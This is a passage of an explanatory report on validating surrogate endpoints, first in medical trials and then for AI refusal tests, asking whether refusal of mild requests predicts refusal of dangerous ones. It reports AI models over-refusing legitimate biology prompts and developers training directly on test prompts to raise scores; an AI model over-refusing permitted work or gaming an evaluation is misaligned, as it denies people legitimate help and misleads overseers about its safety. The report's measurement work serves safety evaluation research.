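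The example meets the first three criteria. The drug changes both the surrogate and the true endpoint, raising the share of corrected patients from 20% to 60% and the death rate from 9% to 12.4%. The surrogate also predicts the true endpoint, since across both arms together 8.75% of corrected patients die, compared with 12% of the others. The example fails the fourth criterion because the drug raises the death rate even among patients with the same surrogate result, from 5% to 10% in corrected patients and from 10% to 16% in uncorrected patients.

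If the fourth criterion had held, the untreated death rates would have applied to treated patients too. The treated arm would have had 30 deaths among its 600 corrected patients and 40 among the other 400, for a total of 70. Someone relying on the surrogate would therefore have predicted 20 fewer deaths than in the untreated arm. Because death rates were higher in the treated arm, it had 124 deaths, which is 54 more than predicted and 34 more than in the untreated arm.

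Taken literally, Prentice's definition does not exclude this drug, because it requires only that the surrogate and the true endpoint either both change or both stay the same, and here both change.

### The proportion explained

Since a trial cannot show that the leftover effect of treatment is exactly zero, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. Let β be the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and β′ its effect after adjusting for the surrogate, which means comparing patients with similar surrogate values. The *proportion explained* is:

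PE = 1 − β′ / β

PE is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole effect (β′ = 0), and 0 if adjusting makes no difference (β′ = β). A researcher might accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of PE is above some value, such as 0.5 or 0.75. Buyse and Molenberghs object that a trial can meet this condition only if the treatment has a massive effect on the true endpoint, and such effects are rare.

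A more basic problem is that PE is not really a proportion, because it can be negative. In the invented heart drug trial, β is an extra 3.4 deaths per 100 patients, while the adjusted effect is between 5 and 6, depending on how one averages the two groups. PE is then between −0.47 and −0.76, but a surrogate cannot explain a negative share of an effect.

Real trials produce such values too. *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) reports a PE of 1.34 for ovarian cancer and −0.94 for a schizophrenia trial. The colorectal cancer estimate was a reasonable-looking 0.51, but its confidence interval ran from −4.97 to 5.99.

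They also show why larger trials would not fully solve the problem. Write α for the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and ρ for the correlation between S and T among patients on the same treatment. Let k be the spread of T among those patients divided by the spread of S. Then, for normally distributed endpoints:

PE = kρ × (α / β)

PE mixes three different things. The correlation ρ describes individual patients, α / β compares the treatment's two effects, and k depends partly on how precisely researchers measure the surrogate. Suppose the treatment affects both endpoints equally, and S and T are perfectly correlated within each arm, so a patient's treatment and surrogate value predict the true endpoint without error. PE then equals k. If T varies half as much as S, PE is 0.5, and a surrogate that predicts perfectly appears to explain half the effect.

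### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial can show how the surrogate and the true endpoint are correlated across patients. But it provides only one pair of treatment effects, α and β, and it takes many pairs to show whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true endpoint.

The standard method comes from Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. It has two stages. In the first, researchers estimate the treatment's effects on both endpoints within each trial. For patient j in trial i:

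Sᵢⱼ = μᵢ + αᵢZᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = νᵢ + βᵢZᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ

μᵢ and νᵢ are the average surrogate and true endpoint in trial i's comparison group, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the treatment's effects on them. εᵢⱼ and δᵢⱼ are how far this patient's surrogate and true endpoint are above or below the averages for their trial and treatment. The model is joint because it allows εᵢⱼ and δᵢⱼ to be correlated.

*Individual-level R²* is the square of that correlation. It measures how well a patient's surrogate endpoint predicts the same patient's true endpoint, after adjusting for differences between trials and treatments.

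The second stage treats each trial as one data point, with αᵢ on the horizontal axis and βᵢ on the vertical, and fits a line. *Trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for:

R²(trial) = cov(αᵢ, βᵢ)² / [var(αᵢ) × var(βᵢ)]

where var is how much an effect varies across trials and cov is how far the two effects vary together. (A fuller version also uses μᵢ to predict βᵢ.) This is the R² that separated disease-free survival in colon cancer from weaker surrogates in the cancer reviews.

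Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid if both values are close enough to 1. According to *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026), regulators also require surrogates in treatment trials to pass tests at both levels. Neither value can be inferred from the other. In the invented heart drug example, the surrogate is correlated with survival in both arms, but the drug's effects on the two are in opposite directions. A surrogate can also be poor at the individual level and good at the trial level, for example when its measurements contain a lot of random error that averages out over a whole trial.

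### What the method found in two diseases

Buyse and colleagues tried their method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. All four compared the same two drug combinations. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the true endpoint was survival.

The older methods were of little help. In the two larger trials, the three-drug combination lengthened the time to progression by about 26% and survival by about 16%. The survival difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.079), so the data did not meet the second Prentice criterion. The proportion explained (PE) was 1.34, because the treatment's estimated effect on survival changed sign after adjustment for the surrogate.

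Four trials were too few for the new method, so Buyse and colleagues treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients. Trial-level R² was 0.94 and individual-level R² was 0.89, and they concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival. The practical gain was modest because most patients died within a year of progression.

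An R² of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, if a few healthier people land in one arm by chance in a hospital with 17 patients, both progression time and survival will be longer in that arm. The estimated effects on the two outcomes will then correlate across hospitals even if the treatment works equally well everywhere. A version of the model that allows for this error gave a similar R² of 0.95, but its standard error was nearly six times as large (0.098, against 0.017). Second, all 50 units tested the same pair of treatments, so their agreement is weak evidence about a drug that works differently.

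They also analysed the eye-disease trial, using the number of letters patients could read. Trial-level R² was 0.69 and individual-level R² was 0.48, and they judged both too low for six-month vision to replace one-year vision. Alonso and colleagues analysed the same trial using a yes-or-no outcome based on lines of vision lost, and found a trial-level R² of only 0.38 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.61). Reducing a measurement to pass or fail can evidently change the assessment of a surrogate considerably.

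The method needs a lot of data. Buyse and colleagues simulated trials with ten patients each and little variation between trials. They could fit the full model in 98% of runs with 50 trials, 83% with 20 and 44% with 10. This is one reason Manyara and colleagues encourage researchers who use a surrogate to also collect the true endpoint as a secondary outcome, since nobody can check the surrogate later without those records.

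### Predicting the result of a new trial

The purpose of all this is to predict the effect on the true endpoint in a new trial that has measured only the surrogate. Call the new trial's effects α₀ (known) and β₀ (unknown), and let ᾱ and β̄ be the average effects in past trials. The prediction is:

predicted β₀ = β̄ + b(α₀ − ᾱ)

where b is the slope of the line, cov(αᵢ, βᵢ) / var(αᵢ). If the new treatment moves the surrogate more than the average past treatment did, the prediction for the true endpoint moves in proportion.

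*The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes three sources of error in this prediction. The new trial gives only an estimate of α₀, and the past trials give only an estimate of the line. The third source is the scatter of true effects around the line, which has variance (1 − R²(trial)) × var(βᵢ) and would remain even with infinitely many patients in every trial. A larger new trial reduces only the error in α₀.

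In the ovarian cancer data, the method predicted an effect on survival of 0.17 (on a logarithmic scale) for one of the smaller trials, which had 274 patients. The trial had found 0.14. The prediction was close, but its standard error was 0.13, so it was compatible with no effect. Buyse and colleagues published predictions for eight units, and all of them were compatible with no effect, despite an R² of about 0.94.

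In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a measure that makes this problem visible. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets one confidently predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. To find it, one draws the prediction interval around the line and finds the value of α₀ at which the edge nearer to zero reaches zero.

Suppose past trials of heart drugs showed one fewer death per 100 patients for every 10-point rise in the percentage of patients whose heart rhythm was corrected, the fitted line passes through zero, and predictions have a standard error of 1 death per 100. If a new drug raises that percentage by α₀ points, the lower 95% limit for lives saved per 100 patients is 0.1 × α₀ − 1.96, which reaches zero when α₀ is about 20. If the drug corrected the rhythm of an extra 15% of patients, the lower limit would be below zero, so we could not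 predict a benefit with that confidence. With a standard error of 2 deaths, the threshold would be about 39 points.

A surrogate is useful if treatment effects often exceed its threshold. Molenberghs and colleagues recommend looking for a threshold well within the range of effects seen in past trials, preferably close to the average. They also recommend including the uncertainty in the fitted line, because a threshold that ignores it describes how good the surrogate could be with unlimited past data.

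A drug can exceed the threshold and still do harm if it behaves unlike its predecessors. The drug in the surrogate paradox example raised the share of corrected patients by 40 percentage points, enough to pass either threshold here, but it increased deaths. The calculation assumes that the new drug behaves like the earlier ones, and surrogate data alone can't test that assumption.

### How high does R² have to be?

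Many researchers and agencies want a simple rule for when a surrogate is good enough. Germany's IQWiG uses the correlation R, rather than R², between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the real outcome. It considers the correlation strong if the lower confidence limit of R is at least 0.85 (R² of about 0.72) and weak if the upper limit is no more than 0.7 (R² of about 0.49). If the correlation is neither strong nor weak, IQWiG can use the surrogate threshold effect.

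Estimates of R² are often imprecise, so it is sensible to use confidence limits. Metastasis-free survival in prostate cancer, for example, would pass a cut-off of 0.7 on its estimated R² but not on its lower confidence limit.

A fixed cut-off has other problems that more data would not remove. R² depends on how much the effects of past treatments varied. Suppose again that the true effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1 death per 100 patients. If the effects of past treatments on deaths had a standard deviation of 3, R² would be 0.89, and if it were 1.5, R² would be 0.56. The surrogate predicts a new drug's effect equally precisely in both cases, but it would pass a cut-off of 0.7 only in the first.

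Technical choices can also move R² across a cut-off. The eye-disease results changed with how researchers recorded vision. In some versions of the model, R² even depends on whether the two treatments are coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1.

R² also doesn't account for how much the decision-maker stands to lose, which is less in early research than in drug approval. Molenberghs and colleagues expect that clinical and other judgement will always play a part, and they note that a surrogate with an R² near 1 may still be of doubtful use if the threshold effect is large. The advantage of cut-offs is that a company cannot negotiate them after seeing its results. A reasonable compromise is to set the required precision in advance for each decision and to report the threshold effect alongside R².

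### Causal approaches

The methods so far describe patterns in data. Another group of methods asks what the treatment causes to happen to each patient.

*Mediation analysis* splits a treatment's effect into an indirect part that runs through the surrogate and a direct part that does not. For the invented heart drug, one might say that better rhythm saved 20 lives per 1,000 patients and that the drug's direct effects killed 54 per 1,000. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) uses direct effects to explain how a surrogate can predict survival even when changes in the surrogate do not. For instance, if a drug's risk of fatal side effects rises along with its benefit through the surrogate, improving the surrogate may not lengthen survival at all.

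The split can mislead, because patients with the same surrogate value in the two arms may be different kinds of people. For example, a drug might correct the rhythm of 400 extra patients per 1,000 without changing anyone's risk of death. Without the drug, 200 patients recover a normal rhythm and 5% of them die, as do 10% of the other 800. With it, the corrected group consists of those 200 low-risk patients and 400 higher-risk ones, and 8.3% of them die. An analyst who compared corrected patients across the arms would find a death rate of 8.3% with the drug and 5% without it. The naive split would wrongly show the drug saving 20 lives through better rhythm and causing 20 deaths directly.

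The problem is that underlying health affects both the rhythm and survival. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (2015) makes the general point that Prentice's approach does not account for such common causes, and that adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. Randomising patients to treatments balances the two arms as a whole, but not the subgroups that form after treatment.

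*Principal stratification* avoids this by grouping patients according to what their surrogate would be under each treatment. If the heart drug never prevents a natural recovery, the groups are patients whose rhythm becomes regular with or without the drug, those whose rhythm only the drug corrects, and those whose rhythm stays irregular either way. The approach requires that a treatment can affect the true endpoint only in patients whose surrogate it changes, a condition its proponents call causal necessity. The surrogate must also predict the true endpoint well in future use.

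These groups are the right ones to compare, but nobody can see who belongs to which, since each patient gets only one treatment. The data from the surrogate paradox example fit the following breakdown perfectly:

| Group | Share of patients | Death rate untreated | Death rate treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected either way | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Corrected only by the drug | 40% | 4% | 12.5% |
| Not corrected either way | 40% | 16% | 16% |

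On this reading, the drug harms only the patients whose rhythm it corrects. Causal necessity holds, but relying on the surrogate would be disastrous. The same data also fit a drug that harms patients in every group, and no analysis of this one trial could show which account is true. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) reports more generally that passing the tests from the causal frameworks does not rule out the surrogate paradox.

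### Five criteria for relying on a surrogate in a new trial

None of the methods above can guarantee that what held in past trials will hold in the next one. International guidelines on trial statistics, which Molenberghs and colleagues quote, therefore call for three things: a biologically plausible link between the surrogate and the outcome, evidence that the surrogate predicts the outcome in patients, and trials in which treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome.

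Stuart Baker and Barnett Kramer of the US National Cancer Institute turned similar ideas into five criteria for a new trial that will measure only the surrogate. They start from a line fitted to past trials, as Buyse and colleagues do, but force it through zero. This constraint means that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate is predicted to have no effect on the true endpoint. It also keeps the result from depending on which treatment in each trial the researchers label as new.

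1. **The extra sample size is acceptable.** Predicting an effect is less precise than observing it, so a trial that uses the surrogate needs more patients to be equally precise. In an invented set of six trials that Baker and Kramer use as an illustration, it would need 1.61 times as many. Researchers have to decide whether finishing earlier is worth that.
2. **The predictions are far enough apart to be informative.** Divide the difference between the highest and lowest predicted effects in past trials by the width of the prediction band. The result should be more than 1, so that the bands for the largest and smallest surrogate effects do not overlap. The six invented trials score 1.18.
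3. **The new treatment works in a similar way to the old ones.** If its mechanism is new, the past trials are probably not relevant.
4. **Later treatment is similar.** Suppose doctors respond to a bad surrogate result with a therapy that did not exist during the past trials. The link between the surrogate and the final outcome may then have changed.
5. **The risk of serious harm after the surrogate is measured is low.** A trial that stops early cannot observe late side effects, so researchers have to judge this risk from what they know about the treatment.

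The first two criteria can be calculated, but the last three require judgement. Those judgements would have been more useful for torcetrapib, because the statin trials that had established LDL cholesterol as a surrogate involved a different mechanism. The third criterion would therefore have given reason to doubt that torcetrapib's effect on LDL predicted a benefit to patients, however well the earlier results fitted a line.

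Baker and Kramer intend this high standard for trials that could change medical practice, and they would relax some of the criteria for preliminary studies. They think the main practical limit on any such method is that researchers rarely understand the biology between the surrogate and the true endpoint well enough.

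## How do the medical criteria apply to refusal tests?

Researchers could validate a low-stakes refusal test as they would a medical surrogate, by checking whether interventions that move it also move refusal of dangerous requests. The terms translate as follows:

| In medicine | In refusal testing |
|---|---|
| Patient | One version of a model, with its safeguards |
| Treatment | An intervention, such as a new training method, filter or model version |
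| Trial | A comparison of a model with and without the intervention, using both mild and dangerous requests |
| Surrogate endpoint | Refusal rate on a low-stakes test |
| True endpoint | Refusal rate on dangerous requests (itself a surrogate for harm) |
| Individual-level association | *Cross-model correlation*: how closely models' scores on one test follow their scores on another |
| Trial-level association | How well interventions' effects on mild refusal predict their effects on dangerous refusal |
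| Surrogate threshold effect | The smallest rise in mild refusal from which one can confidently predict some rise in dangerous refusal |
| Surrogate paradox | An intervention raises mild refusal, which goes with dangerous refusal across models, yet lowers dangerous refusal |

The "patient" in a refusal test is the model, rather than each of the hundreds of requests in the test. Researchers have to measure both endpoints on the same patient, and a model can receive both mild and dangerous requests, while no single request is both.

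Correlation across models is only loosely comparable to individual-level association in a drug trial, and it is a cruder measure. Patients in one arm of a trial all get the same treatment, while two models usually differ in developer, size, training and filters at once.

### Differences between models and effects of interventions

Models that refuse mild requests can also be the ones that refuse dangerous requests, even if raising a model's refusal of mild requests doesn't raise its refusal of dangerous ones. An intervention could also raise both kinds of refusal even if, across models, refusing mild requests doesn't predict refusing dangerous ones.

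Suppose three models refuse 30%, 60% and 90% of mild requests, and 20%, 50% and 80% of dangerous ones. The two rates are perfectly correlated across the models. Each developer then trains its model to refuse requests for insults, which raises mild refusal by 8 points and leaves dangerous refusal unchanged. The correlation is still perfect, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of the training would have wrongly expected dangerous refusal to rise by 8 points too.

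Now suppose the three models refuse 70%, 40% and 70% of dangerous requests. Updates then raise both the mild and dangerous refusal rates by 2 points for one model, 5 for another and 8 for the third. The change in mild refusal predicts the change in dangerous refusal exactly, even though the two rates were uncorrelated across models before the updates.

Something like the first case has happened with over-refusal. In the biology test by Marshall and colleagues, models that refused the most hazardous prompts also tended to refuse the most legitimate ones. But when four models were retested, none moved by more than about 2 points on the legitimate prompts, though three moved by at least 12 on the hazardous ones. The pattern across models would have suggested that Gemini 3.1 Pro, having become much stricter, would refuse many more legitimate prompts, but it did not.

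*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. This result is useful for comparing models, but a developer can't infer from it whether making a particular model stricter would also make it safer.

Training a model to refuse one type of request can even weaken its refusal of another. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to give psychologically informed refusals. The model did well on the kinds of request it had trained on, but it refused only 17.0% of 200 unsafe prompts from another public test, compared with 59.0% for the base model. That test covers everyday unsafe requests, so the result is not evidence about mass-casualty ones.

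### The evidence each use needs

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that researchers should validate particular claims, and that stronger claims need more evidence. The four uses of a low-stakes score make quite different claims:

| Use | What must be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between models | Models that refuse more mild requests also refuse more dangerous ones | Cross-model correlation among models like the ones on offer |
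| Judging an intervention | Interventions that raise mild refusal more also raise dangerous refusal more | Trial-level association across comparable interventions, and a threshold effect |
| Tracking a model over time | The same relation holds for changes the provider does not announce | Trial-level association across successive versions, and regular direct checks |
| Certifying a level of protection | The low-stakes score predicts the dangerous refusal rate itself, on every subject that matters | Predictions with narrow margins of error, checked against direct tests subject by subject |

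A high correlation may not be enough even for choosing between models. A low-stakes test could distinguish the most cautious models from the least cautious and still be useless for choosing between two of the most cautious.

Certification is the hardest to support. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk. At one step, the developer replaces a claim about the real world (the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities) with a claim about a test (it fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks). The template requires the developer to state separately that the tasks are representative, and to support this with expert input or baseline experiments. An argument that a model will refuse dangerous requests because it refuses mild ones needs the same kind of supporting claim.

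There is also no accepted pass mark for low-stakes tests to predict. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models.

### Trial-level association in language-model products

The most direct application of trial-level association to language models comes from commercial software. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when a team can justify releasing a new version of a product, such as a customer-support chatbot, based only on how its replies score on a fixed set of tasks. The team can get these scores quickly. It could also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and measures outcomes such as whether their problems get solved.

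The paper concerns product outcomes and contains no data on refusal or misuse. Its mathematics carries over because it needs only two numbers per intervention, the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the outcome. It distinguishes four kinds of validity:

| Kind | Question about a product test | Equivalent for a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Does the grader agree with people about individual replies? | Does the grader recognise refusals? |
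| Cross-system | Does the test rank different models as people would? | Do models rank alike on mild and dangerous requests? |
| Unit-level | Within one experiment, does the change affect a user's outcome only through that user's surrogate value? | None at the level of a request, since no request is both mild and dangerous |
| Trial-level | Do changes' effects on the score predict their effects on users? | Do interventions' effects on mild refusal predict their effects on dangerous refusal? |

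Developers usually check output-level and cross-system validity, but a decision to release a change depends on trial-level validity.

Schultzberg proves that neither unit-level nor trial-level validity implies the other by constructing an example of each without the other. In one example, each change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 units and affects a user's outcome only through the surrogate, so every experiment meets the Prentice criteria. But a coin toss decides whether a higher surrogate helps or hurts under each change, and the strength of the link adjusts so that the average outcome always moves by exactly 1 unit, up or down. The size of the surrogate effect therefore doesn't predict the effect on the outcome, and half of the changes do harm.

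In the other example, every change has the same effect on the surrogate as on the outcome, so the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. But each user's surrogate value is only a noisy measure of what the change did. Among users with the same surrogate value, those who got the new version still have different average outcomes from those who did not, so the fourth Prentice criterion fails.

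### Correcting for noise

Random error in the measured effects adds scatter, which lowers R² and can obscure a real association. In Schultzberg's example, true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. For the user outcome, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so half is real. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

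The correction subtracts the known error variance from each observed variance before calculating R². The covariance needs no adjustment if the two sets of errors are unrelated. In this configuration, the squared covariance is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the observed variances (5 × 0.18) gives an R² of 0.24, while using the corrected variances (4 × 0.09) gives 0.6.

Schultzberg simulated sets of 200 interventions with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53, but individual corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17. Few developers are likely to have measured both kinds of refusal across 200 safeguard changes, so estimates for refusal tests would probably be less precise.

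Noise matters for refusal tests because many of the effects are small. If a model refuses half of 100 prompts, its refusal rate has a standard error of 5 points. The difference in refusal rate between two such models has a standard error of about 7 points if they respond independently. Using the same prompts for both should reduce this error, but a test of that size could still miss a change of a few points. A study that found little association between mild and dangerous refusal would have to rule out noise as the reason.

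Correlated errors have the opposite effect and inflate R². When Schultzberg set the correlation between the two sets of errors to 0.5, the estimated R² was 0.98, although the true value was 0.6. In refusal research, this could happen if a grader misread a new model version's style on both the mild and the dangerous test.

Even when R² is fairly high, most changes may still need an A/B test. Suppose the true R² is 0.6 and the team accepts at most a 10% risk that a released change fails to help users. The team could then release a change without an A/B test only if the score rose by at least 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect in this setting. About 14% of changes would meet that threshold, and 6% would score badly enough to reject without a test. The other 80% would need an A/B test. If R² were 0.9, 57% of changes would still need one.

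### When the grader is less accurate on one version

More data does not help if the grader's error rates differ between the two versions. In another of Schultzberg's examples, an old version gives good replies 63% of the time and a new one 65%, a real gain of 2 points. The grader wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It correctly passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it marks down the new style.

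- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% pass
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% pass

The 2-point gain appears as a 0.25-point loss. Adding tasks would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. If the team knew only that the grader's accuracy might differ between versions by up to 3 points, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

A grader with the same error rates on both versions distorts the results much less. If it grades 90% of good replies and 95% of bad replies correctly, it shrinks every measured effect by 15% but leaves the signs and R² unchanged.

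Refusal graders plausibly have this problem. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-matching classifier with a panel of three judge models on 150 prompts. The two agreed on 97.3% of them, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the classifier had missed. If training taught a model to hedge its refusals more, its refusal rate would therefore appear to fall. They also chose judge models from companies whose models were not being compared, since models can rate their own output too highly. The most direct check is for people to label a sample of replies from both versions of the model.

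### The Upworthy test

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. For 183 headline changes, GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have lowered R² only to about 68% of its true value. Even after correcting for noise, R² was 0.023. To justify adopting a headline without an A/B test, the score would have had to rise by 134 points, but the scale only goes up to 100. The rule therefore required an A/B test for all 183 changes.

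This is weak evidence about automated scores in general, because clarity and clicks are different things and Schultzberg chose the pair partly for that reason. But it does show that precise measurement can't make a surrogate useful if it tracks the wrong thing. A low-stakes refusal test could likewise give very stable scores that have little to do with how models respond to dangerous requests.

Schultzberg also warns against pooling different kinds of intervention. For example, a group of minor updates might lower both the score and the outcome by 3 units on average, while a group of major updates raises both by 3. If the two effects are unrelated within each group and each has a variance of 1, the R² is zero in each group but 0.81 in the combined data, which mainly reflect the gap between the groups. Schultzberg calls validation across different models the "extreme case" of this mistake,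 since models differ much more than successive versions of one product. Refusal researchers would need to analyse interventions such as new filters separately from small changes in training.

### Where refusal tests are easier to validate

A patient gets only one treatment, but a developer can copy a model, change one copy and repeatedly send both the same requests. It can then see which responses the intervention changed, which is what principal stratification tries to infer about patients. Outside researchers have less control because a provider can alter a model without keeping the old version available. Grok 4.20's refusal rate on Marshall and colleagues' hazardous prompts fell from 80.2% to 68.0% between May and July 2026, and outside researchers could not rerun the May version.

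Authorised testers can also observe refusal of dangerous requests directly, without waiting years as the researchers in Lp(a)HORIZON did for heart attacks. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, withheld their text and published each model's results. Refusal rates ranged from 1.3% for three models to 100% for seven.

Criterion validity is a test's agreement with an accepted standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves it out because no such standard exists for what the paper studies. For low-stakes refusal tests, direct tests of dangerous requests could be the standard.

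If direct tests are possible, the case for a surrogate is weaker than in medicine. Low-stakes tests are mainly useful for researchers who lack the authorised access needed for direct tests, and for frequent checks between direct tests.

### Where the medical analogy is too generous

**Developers can train on the surrogate.** Drug companies choose compounds that improve a surrogate, but a model developer can train directly on the test's prompts until the score rises. Marshall and colleagues held out some prompts to detect this.

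Schultzberg simulated a similar problem, in which gains on the score beyond a certain point slightly hurt users. The share of released changes that failed to help rose to 31%, above the promised maximum of 10%. The remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs, because the team no longer tested the changes with the largest apparent gains. Auditing a random sample of those changes revealed the problem far more often.

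**Adversaries choose the requests.** A drug's average effect is informative because patients don't look for the circumstances in which it fails. Someone seeking dangerous help looks for a model's failures and can also choose the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of Marshall and colleagues' 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Raising one model's refusal rate from 90% to 95% may do little to stop a person who can find the 5% of requests it still answers or switch to another model. For dangerous requests, the weakest model may matter more than the average, and trial-level R² as usually calculated describes averages.

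**Models are not independent.** Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for others. The 95% confidence interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for repeated use of the same prompts, but 5.7 to 77.6 when they allowed for many answers coming from the same model. Separate models can also behave almost identically. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched runs, so counting both adds almost no information.

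*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in ordinary question-answering. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. Marshall and colleagues' 52 models came from 10 developers, so a correlation across them is based on far fewer than 52 independent observations. Similarly, testing one training method on three sibling models is closer to running one trial than three.

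**The next intervention may be of a new kind.** Schultzberg's method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as past ones, which the paper calls its strongest assumption. Medicine has the same problem with new drugs and sometimes with new patients. *SurroPilot* (2026) notes that a cancer surrogate can predict well in one molecular subgroup and poorly in another.

Models also fall into subgroups, for example by size. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the hazardous biology prompts, while larger Claude models of the same generation refused just over 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic concentrating its strongest protections in its most capable models. A relation between refusing mild requests and refusing dangerous ones that is found in large models might therefore not hold in small ones.

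The type of safeguard also changes faster than most drug classes do. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro suddenly switched to refusals by the provider's interface. Even a long record of how refusal training had affected low-stakes and dangerous requests would have been a poor basis for predicting the effect of that switch.

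## Do models that refuse milder requests also refuse dangerous ones?

Even the least demanding use of a low-stakes refusal test, choosing between models, depends on a good correlation across models between refusing mild requests and refusing dangerous ones. Studies from 2026 report correlations between refusal tests ranging from about zero to above 0.9. The highest are between tests that cover similar topics, so they don't show that a test about insults predicts how models respond to requests about weapons.

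### Is there a single trait behind refusal?

If a single trait, general strictness, determined which requests a model refuses, any good refusal test would measure it, and researchers could use mild requests to predict how the model responds to dangerous ones. Psychologists have long had methods for checking whether exam questions measure one ability or several, and AI researchers now apply those methods to models.

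The main method is *item response theory*. It treats each model as a person sitting an exam and each request as a question, or item, that the model passes by refusing. In its most common form, the chance that a model refuses an item is:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's strictness and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose strictness equals the difficulty refuses half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of refusal rises as strictness passes b. Researchers estimate all three from a table of which models refused which items. If refusal depends on several traits, each model has several values of θ, and different items depend on different ones.

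Suppose a is 2 for every item and a model has a strictness of 1. The model refuses a request for a racist joke (difficulty 0) about 88% of the time, a blatant request for a weapon (difficulty −1) 98% of the time, and a dangerous request that models tend not to recognise (difficulty 2) only 12% of the time. So even if refusal were a single trait, a low-stakes score could not predict the refusal rate on dangerous requests until someone had sent those requests to models to measure their difficulty.

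*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for a single trait in HELM Safety, a public comparison run by Stanford University that averages five sets of tests into one safety score. Four of the five sets appear to measure refusal of harmful requests. Across 81 models, three of those four had average pass rates between 92% and 94%. These three are *saturated*, meaning that almost every model scores near the maximum, so they can't separate the models by how they respond to dangerous requests. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

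The researchers hid a fifth of the results on 398 HarmBench items, fitted item response models to the rest and predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with five random splits. Their measure of error was log-loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction gives less probability to what actually happened. Converting log-loss back into a probability makes the differences easier to read:

| Traits assumed | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
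|---|---|---|
| One, standard version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three (direct requests, requests set in a longer text, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven (one for each category of harm) | 0.255 | 77% |

A forecaster who knew only the average pass rate would score about 53%. One trait therefore accounts for most of what can be predicted, but using three traits gave better predictions in every split.

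Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with judging a request harmful. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, a statistical model with separate traits for direct and contextual requests still beat one with a single trait in all five splits, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%.

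In the seven-trait model, the correlations between categories such as harassment, cybercrime, and chemical and biological harm were often between about 0.65 and 0.85. Copyright was less closely related to the other categories, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.64. At 0.65, one category accounts for 42% of the variation between models in another, and at 0.85 it accounts for 72%. Using one category to predict another would probably distinguish a very strict model from a very permissive one, but it would often put two similar models in the wrong order. These correlations are between estimated traits, which filter out some of the noise in raw scores.

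Models from different developers can also have the same overall score while refusing different things. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's models with Anthropic's on overall strictness and found 13 items on which the matched models still differed. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained.

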